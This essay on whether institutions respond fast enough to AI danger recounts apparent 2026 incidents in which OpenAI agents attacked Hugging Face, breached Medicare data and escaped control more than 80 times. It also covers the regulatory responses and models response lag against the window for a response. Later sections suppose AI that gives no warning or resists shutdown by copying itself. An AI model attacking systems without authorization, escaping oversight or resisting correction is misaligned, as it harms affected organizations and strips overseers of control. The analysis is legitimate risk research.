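Governments took months to react, while companies had reacted within days or weeks. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and sent a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

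California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, 119 days after the company found that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It was the first state lawsuit over the attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and put growth ahead of safety. He also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas mainly with public information and heavily edited messages. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly, told the affected organizations and published an independent report. It also said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

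California's suit against OpenAI is evidence that a government can act against an industry it depends on. AI-related companies in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta sued under existing rules against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so he did not need a new law.

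The financial penalties may be small. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, though another way of counting could produce a far larger sum. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more, but it could take years.

Existing law was less useful in Australia. According to HeadTopics, the agent had broken no current law, and federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach minor, and OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty.

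Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator and mandatory standards, but some of the recommendations behind his plan are cautious. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). The government published the recommendations without the findings that led to them, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the recommendations are adequate.

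A parliamentary committee with members from both main parties had gone further in October. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety, and giving security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI has said it would support compulsory incident reporting. That removes one common cause of delay, industry opposition, which held back rules on derivatives and bank capital for years.

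In the United States, where Congress was still debating its AI bills, the incidents had led to no binding federal rule by early December.

### Did people catch the incidents in time?

An optimist can point out that nobody is known to have suffered serious harm. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, and the Medicare statistics did not identify anyone. The attack on Hugging Face also prompted the companies to look for other cases. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Anthropic checked hundreds of millions of records and told the Australian committee that it had found no similar cases on Australian websites. This fits James's immune-system argument, because one early harm led people to find and fix others.

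A pessimist can answer that much of this depended on luck and on the companies' own choices. OpenAI's monitoring did not stop the attack on Hugging Face, and the Medicare breach might have stayed hidden without the review that followed. Companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and some only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September OpenAI promised to err on the side of transparency. Two months later, California counted 27 incidents that OpenAI had made public, but the company had admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. Most of those 80 or more cases may have been trivial, since losing control does not mean an attack succeeded, but outsiders could not check.

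For the independent report, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini, which left out the missed warnings of May and June. A list of discovered incidents is also not enough to judge how well companies detect incidents, because it omits the ones they never found.

The optimist is right about how quickly companies can act once they know something is wrong. OpenAI stopped some of its work immediately in July, and by September it could detect an escape within minutes. The pessimist has the better case on noticing problems and making lasting reforms. OpenAI missed two warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, and another agent got online after the company had tightened its security. Outsiders still got most of their information from the companies, and no government had yet made a binding rule based on what it learned from these incidents.

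## What do these speeds imply for low estimates of AI catastrophe?

Institutions have often acted within days of accepting that a danger was real, but accepting it could take years, and lasting reform usually took years more. The table compares emergency responses with structural reforms in six cases. The times in the fourth column start only when the danger was plain, such as at Lehman's failure or the second 737 MAX crash.

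| Shock | Emergency response | Lag from first warning | Lag once the danger was plain | Structural reform | Lag from first warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement on social media | Facebook bans Myanmar's army commander | 4.8 years | 1 year | Germany's NetzDG | 5.7 years |
| 2008 financial crisis | Federal Reserve lends to AIG | 14.3 years | 1 day | Clearing of common swaps | 18.8 years |
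| COVID-19 | British lockdown | 66 days | 10 days | Pandemic Agreement | At least 6.9 years |
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists pause experiments | 1 year | 1 year | US guidelines | 3 years |
| Boeing 737 MAX | United States grounds the plane | 135 days | 3 days | Stricter approval of aircraft | At least 2.1 years |
| AI | OpenAI stops some work after the Hugging Face attack | 23 days | Same day | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | At least 10.5 years |

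One of the two AI lags starts from an alert inside OpenAI in June 2026, and the other from a research paper in June 2016. The six cases give a rough idea of which speeds are realistic, but they are not a random sample, so their averages are a poor guide to institutions in general.

### A model of lag and window

Nobody knows how long institutions will take to respond to a dangerous AI, or how long they will have. Let L be the response lag and T the response window, both in years from the first credible warning. The response fails if L is greater than T.

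Delays can't be shorter than zero, and a few last much longer than the rest. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. If L and T are independent and both lognormal, the chance of failure is:

P(L > T) = Φ((ln m_L − ln m_T) / √(σ_L² + σ_T²))

Here m_L is the median lag (half of all responses would take longer), m_T is the median window, and ln is the natural logarithm. σ_L and σ_T are the standard deviations of ln L and ln T, and measure how uncertain each time is. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, so Φ(0) is 50 per cent.

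Suppose σ is 1 for both. Each time then has roughly a two-thirds chance of falling within a factor of 2.7 of its median. For a median lag of four years, that range is 1.5 to 11 years. The six reforms in the table have a spread of about 0.8, if we count the unfinished ones as ending now.

With a median lag of four years and a median window of one year, the numerator is ln 4 − ln 1, or 1.39. Dividing by √2 gives 0.98, so the chance of failure is Φ(0.98), or 84 per cent. The same method gives the other chances of failure.

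| Median lag | One-year window | Four-year window | Twelve-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| 1 year | 50% | 16% | 4% |
| 4 years | 84% | 50% | 22% |
| 10 years | 95% | 74% | 45% |

These figures are only illustrative. Four years is a fairly generous assumption for structural reform, since four of the six reforms took longer. Three months is about as fast as the British lockdown and the 737 MAX grounding. But the emergency responses in the table vary much more than the reforms, with a spread of about 2. If the lag has that spread, the chance that a three-month response misses a one-year window rises from 16 to 27 per cent.

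The lag L and the window T may also be related. If dangers that leave little time also alarm people sooner, short windows will tend to come with short lags. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of L and T, the chance that a four-year response misses a twelve-year window falls from 22 to 14 per cent. But the chance that it misses a one-year window rises from 84 to 92 per cent, because an unusually long window would then tend to come with a long lag.

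The model counts every timely response as a success. This overstates how effective institutions are, because a response can arrive in time and still be too weak, like a European lockdown against a virus as contagious as Omicron.

### Working backwards from a low estimate

Suppose dangerous AI systems have a 10 per cent chance of arising this century, and only institutions can prevent them from causing an existential catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is then 10 per cent times the chance that institutions fail. An estimate of 0.12 per cent, the median among the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics, therefore requires institutions to succeed 98.8 per cent of the time. An estimate of 1 per cent requires a success rate of 90 per cent.

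In the lag-and-window model with both spreads at 1, a 98.8 per cent chance of responding in time requires a median window about 24 times as long as the median lag. The window has to be about 97 years if the necessary response takes four years, or about six years if a three-month emergency response is enough.

With greater certainty about both times, the window could be shorter. If both spreads were 0.5, it would have to be only about five times the lag, or 20 years for a four-year reform. But anyone who claims that much certainty would need to justify it, since the lags of past reforms varied more than that even though their dates are known.

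A forecaster can also expect some people to survive after institutions fail. If failure leads to an existential catastrophe only 20 per cent of the time, the required success rate falls to 94 per cent, which is still higher than any rate in the table for a four-year response.

### What if one weakness defeats every safeguard?

Forecasters often reach low estimates by multiplying the chances that each safeguard fails. A forecaster might count on companies, regulators, insurers and foreign governments, and give each an 80 per cent chance of stopping a dangerous AI. If their failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 per cent. If a dangerous AI that none of them stops has a 20 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the estimate is about 0.03 per cent.

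If there is also a 5 per cent chance that AI develops too fast for any of the safeguards to work, that possibility alone adds 5 per cent times 20 per cent, or 1 per cent, to the estimate. The estimate becomes more than 30 times as large, even though each safeguard still works about as well as before in the other 95 per cent of cases. Adding a fifth or sixth safeguard barely lowers it, because AI would develop too fast for those as well.

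Institutions have had weaknesses in common before. Banks, rating agencies and regulators all underestimated losses on American mortgages. Most Western governments wasted the same few weeks in early 2020. In 2026 Australian officials could not respond to the Medicare breach until OpenAI told them about it. Insurers and courts also depend on AI companies for much of their information.

A weakness that many governments share is rarely shared by all of them. South Korea and Taiwan acted quickly against COVID-19 while other countries waited, and their own people benefited. This is less reassuring for AI, because a country that regulates its own laboratories well may not be able to protect itself from a dangerous system built elsewhere.

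The 5 and 20 per cent figures are illustrations too. Someone who thinks even an unchecked AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe would add only 0.05 per cent. The calculation matters most for people who think the danger would be serious without institutions.

### Civilisation has survived everything so far

None of the six shocks in the table was likely to kill everyone, so humanity's survival is weak evidence that institutions acted in time. This weakens the argument of some optimists, who expect humanity to survive AI because it has survived every earlier technological shock. Institutions were sometimes too late to prevent smaller disasters. Facebook did not act before the mass killing in Myanmar, the Federal Reserve did not prevent a severe recession, and the FAA did not prevent the second 737 MAX crash.

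Even six clear successes would not be enough to support a low estimate. Institutions that failed 39 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding six times in a row. Ruling out a failure rate above 1.2 per cent with the same confidence would take about 250 successes and no failures, all independent and comparable to AI. People forget successes, so there are certainly more than the famous ones, but most of them involved dangers that were smaller, slower or easier to reverse.

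### Would an emergency halt be enough?

This objection is better, because a halt only has to hold until something else makes AI safe. If people can stop a dangerous project within three months and keep it stopped, the slowness of legislatures matters much less.

How much less depends on how long the halt lasts. OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 lasted 25 days in total, the general pause in recombinant DNA research lasted seven months, and the American grounding of the 737 MAX lasted 20 months. Suppose a future halt lasts a median of four years, and reform also takes a median of four years from the day the halt begins. With a one-year window, the halt comes too late 16 per cent of the time. In half of the remaining cases, it ends before the reform is ready. The total chance of failure is 16 per cent plus half of 84 per cent, or 58 per cent.

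That is much lower than the 84 per cent for reform without a halt. If the halt held for a median of 12 years, the chance of failure would fall further, to about 35 per cent. Both figures are far above the 1.2 per cent that the sceptics' median allows in the backward calculation.

The timing of a halt matters as well as its length. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a takeoff that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and lasts 18 months at full speed. Its inputs are judgments rather than measurements. They come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and include a 75 per cent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI during those 18 months.

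In this scenario, about three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, because capability rises slowly at first and then very fast. An early pause therefore adds little risk while it lasts, and whatever safety researchers learn during it makes every later model less dangerous. A company that waits until the danger is obvious will have missed the time when a pause adds the least risk.

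Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep monthly risk below a fixed ceiling and to limit development delays to a year so that no rival could overtake. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Reaching the ceiling would require halving the danger 5.8 times. Each halving would take 2.9 months even if a company devoted all its computing power to safety research, so reaching the ceiling would take at least 17 months.

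The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay. But nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. If the research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule will allow both promises to be kept.

One workable policy is to spend a year entirely on safety research and then follow the original development schedule a year late. If research is 69 per cent as productive as assumed, this policy barely keeps the risk below the ceiling, leaving an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe. Customers also lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received from AI services over five years.

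Someone who thinks 75 per cent is far too high can assume a lower risk. If the risk at full speed were 10 per cent, the same policy would reduce it to roughly 0.6 per cent, so a pause can, in principle, justify a low estimate. However, Gan assumes that the rule is in force from the first day and that the company obeys it. If the government only started work on the rule that day and took four years, the rule would take effect long after the takeoff had ended.

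### Could AI speed up institutions?

AI could help officials read incident reports, test models and draft rules. OpenAI has already used AI agents to find weaknesses in its own defences. Such uses of AI might shorten the recognition lag, which was the longest part of many past delays.

Removing the recognition lag would still leave a long wait in most cases. Britain would still have needed 6.5 years to pass and enforce its Online Safety Act, and the United States 4.5 years to regulate common swaps. AI can draft a bill in minutes, but it can't bring an election forward or make a hostile committee agree. Courts also have to give both sides time to argue.

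AI may shorten the window too. In the lag-and-window model, the chance of failure depends on the ratio of the median lag to the median window, so halving both leaves it unchanged. But if AI cuts the median window from four years to one and the median lag only from four years to two, the chance of failure rises from 50 to 69 per cent.

Whether the window will shrink like this depends partly on how much AI speeds up its own development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines what it would take for progress to keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computer chips. It estimates that each one-point gain on an index of AI capability, which combines results from many tests, would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

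The actual gain has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and see evidence that the figure is rising. Regulation could still hold AI back, as could shortages of chips, data or human judgement. The estimate is therefore some evidence against an imminent explosion in capabilities, but the window could still shorten.

### Hidden warnings and resistance to correction

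The model may also understate the chance of failure. It measures both the response time and the window from the first credible warning, but an AI that behaved well until it could do great damage might give no warning. If there is a 10 per cent chance of this, a three-month response to a one-year window fails about 25 per cent of the time instead of 16. In the backward calculation, an estimate of 0.12 per cent allows a failure rate of only 1.2 per cent, and a 1.2 per cent chance of no useful warning would account for all of it.

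A dangerous AI might also resist correction. When the air safety regulator grounded the 737 MAX, it could be sure that the planes would stay on the ground. An AI agent that had copied itself to other computers, or persuaded people to protect it, might keep running after a government ordered it to stop. In that case, the implementation lag might never end, even though the decision lag was over.

The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's staff found the Medicare breach, though it took them 54 days, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face left records that investigators could study. These incidents suggest that today's systems are not very good at hiding, but they are weaker evidence about much more capable systems.

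A hidden danger need not end in extinction either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a growing gap between what AI can do and what people can control, but adds that this does not by itself prove that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may have been stronger than necessary. It also separates the steps from an accident to extinction. The harm has to spread, attempts to stop it have to fail, and the survivors have to be unable to recover. Evidence for one step does not establish the others, so a forecaster can be pessimistic about warnings and still consider extinction unlikely.

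### The sceptics have other reasons

Most of the sceptics' arguments were not about institutions, so evidence that institutions adapt slowly should change their estimates only as far as those estimates depend on quick adaptation.

The table shows how much this matters for three imaginary forecasters who all estimate 0.12 per cent but reach that figure differently. The last two columns show what each should conclude if institutions actually fail 22 per cent of the time (the rate for a four-year response with a twelve-year window) or 50 per cent of the time (the rate for a four-year response with a four-year window).

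| Reliance on institutions | Chance that the danger arises | Assumed chance that institutions fail | Estimate | Estimate if they fail 22% of the time | Estimate if they fail 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 10% | 1.2% | 0.12% | 2.2% | 5% |
| Partial | 1% | 12% | 0.12% | 0.22% | 0.5% |
| Slight | 0.2% | 60% | 0.12% | 0.04% | 0.1% |

A forecaster who relies heavily on institutions has to raise the estimate at least 18-fold, after which it is no longer low. A forecaster who relies on them only slightly should lower the estimate, because institutions are better than this forecaster assumed. Even if institutions always failed, the second forecaster's estimate would rise only to 0.2 per cent. The most an estimate can rise is by a factor of one divided by the assumed chance that institutions fail.

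Readers usually can't tell from a published estimate which of these forecasters made it. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a post on the blog Unfolding Atlas, recommends conditional forecasts instead. A forecaster would give one probability of catastrophe if governments regulate AI strictly and companies invest heavily in safety, and another if they don't. The gap between the two would show how much the overall estimate depends on institutions. Conditional forecasts might also explain some of the disagreement about AI risk, since people who seem to disagree may be imagining different institutional responses.

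Conditional forecasts also help with James's warning paradox, in which worry about AI makes catastrophe less likely. A commenter on the post pointed out that a forecast can usually account for its own effect. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent if everyone believes it is zero, and falls by four percentage points for each percentage point of risk people believe in. A forecast of 2 per cent is then correct, because believing it lowers the risk by eight points, from 10 per cent to 2 per cent.

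For 0.12 per cent to be correct in the same way, people would have to react far more strongly, with every tenth of a percentage point in the believed risk lowering the real risk by about eight points. James can reasonably give a low estimate while others remain worried, but everyone could safely hold it only if a risk of about one in 800 alarmed people enough to remove nearly all the danger.

### What do economists say about learning before scaling up?

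Institutions that can't respond faster may be able to gain time by slowing the technology. Economists have studied when this is worth the lost benefits, and their answers depend largely on how people learn about harm.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) models a new technology that makes the economy grow faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries that have already adopted it will be unable to go back. In the model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the industries where it could do the least damage. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident in the technology and can adopt it more widely.

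In one example, the chance that the technology will ever cause a disaster starts at 20 per cent. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the industries using the technology cannot switch back to the old one. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology's output grows by 2.6 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

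Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a better technology should spread more slowly when its possible damage exceeds its benefits. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. The benefits of a fast-growing technology also lie mostly in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices only a small part of them. When the possible damage is small, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

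People learn slowly by waiting in this model. After 20 years without a disaster, the 20 per cent chance falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. Meanwhile, companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the harm. The government can correct this by taxing the technology's use in each industry according to the danger, or by keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until people know more.

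Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans assumes instead that people discover harms only through use, and he reaches different conclusions. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two equally weighted periods but may also cause harm of 4 in each. If nobody can learn anything, the technology is worth using only if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. If full use in the first period reveals any harm, and people can then stop, it is worth trying if that chance is below 40 per cent.

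If people can't stop using a technology, Gans finds that the chance to learn about it should lead a regulator who would otherwise have allowed full use to go more slowly. A regulator who would otherwise have banned it may do better to try it on a small scale. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a compromise in which regulators either release a system at once or test it in a controlled setting first. After a test, they either release it publicly or withdraw it.

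For most products, Gans's assumption is probably more realistic. Researchers did not discover in the laboratory what social media would do to teenagers, and Gans was writing mainly about harms of that kind, such as job losses and misinformation. But nobody can learn from use that a system causes extinction and then withdraw it. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) also finds that measures taken after the harm, especially liability, work better than advance restrictions in many cases, but those measures fail for extinction too.

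*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning from waiting. In the model, a company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others, and it can't undo an increase in scale. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator best protects against the worst case by capping how far the company can scale up in each period and raising the cap as evidence comes in. A company that learns something alarming can still go more slowly than the cap allows.

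The regulator also never has a reason to abandon this policy for a better one. Other policies with the same worst-case guarantee lack this advantage, so companies might expect the regulator to give in later.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the result still holds if slower scaling also gives institutions time to write rules and researchers time to develop protections. They do not say how low the cap should be or who should set it. With hindsight, they consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature, because people had learned a great deal from more powerful systems without significant harm. Their paper is dated 2 June 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The known damage was small, so the attack doesn't refute their judgement, but it shows how quickly the evidence can change.

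All these models assume a regulator who can act as soon as the evidence justifies it. A real speed limit would require structural reform: a law, an agency to measure scale, and probably an agreement with other countries. A speed limit can therefore protect people from slow institutions only if those institutions adopt it before it is needed.
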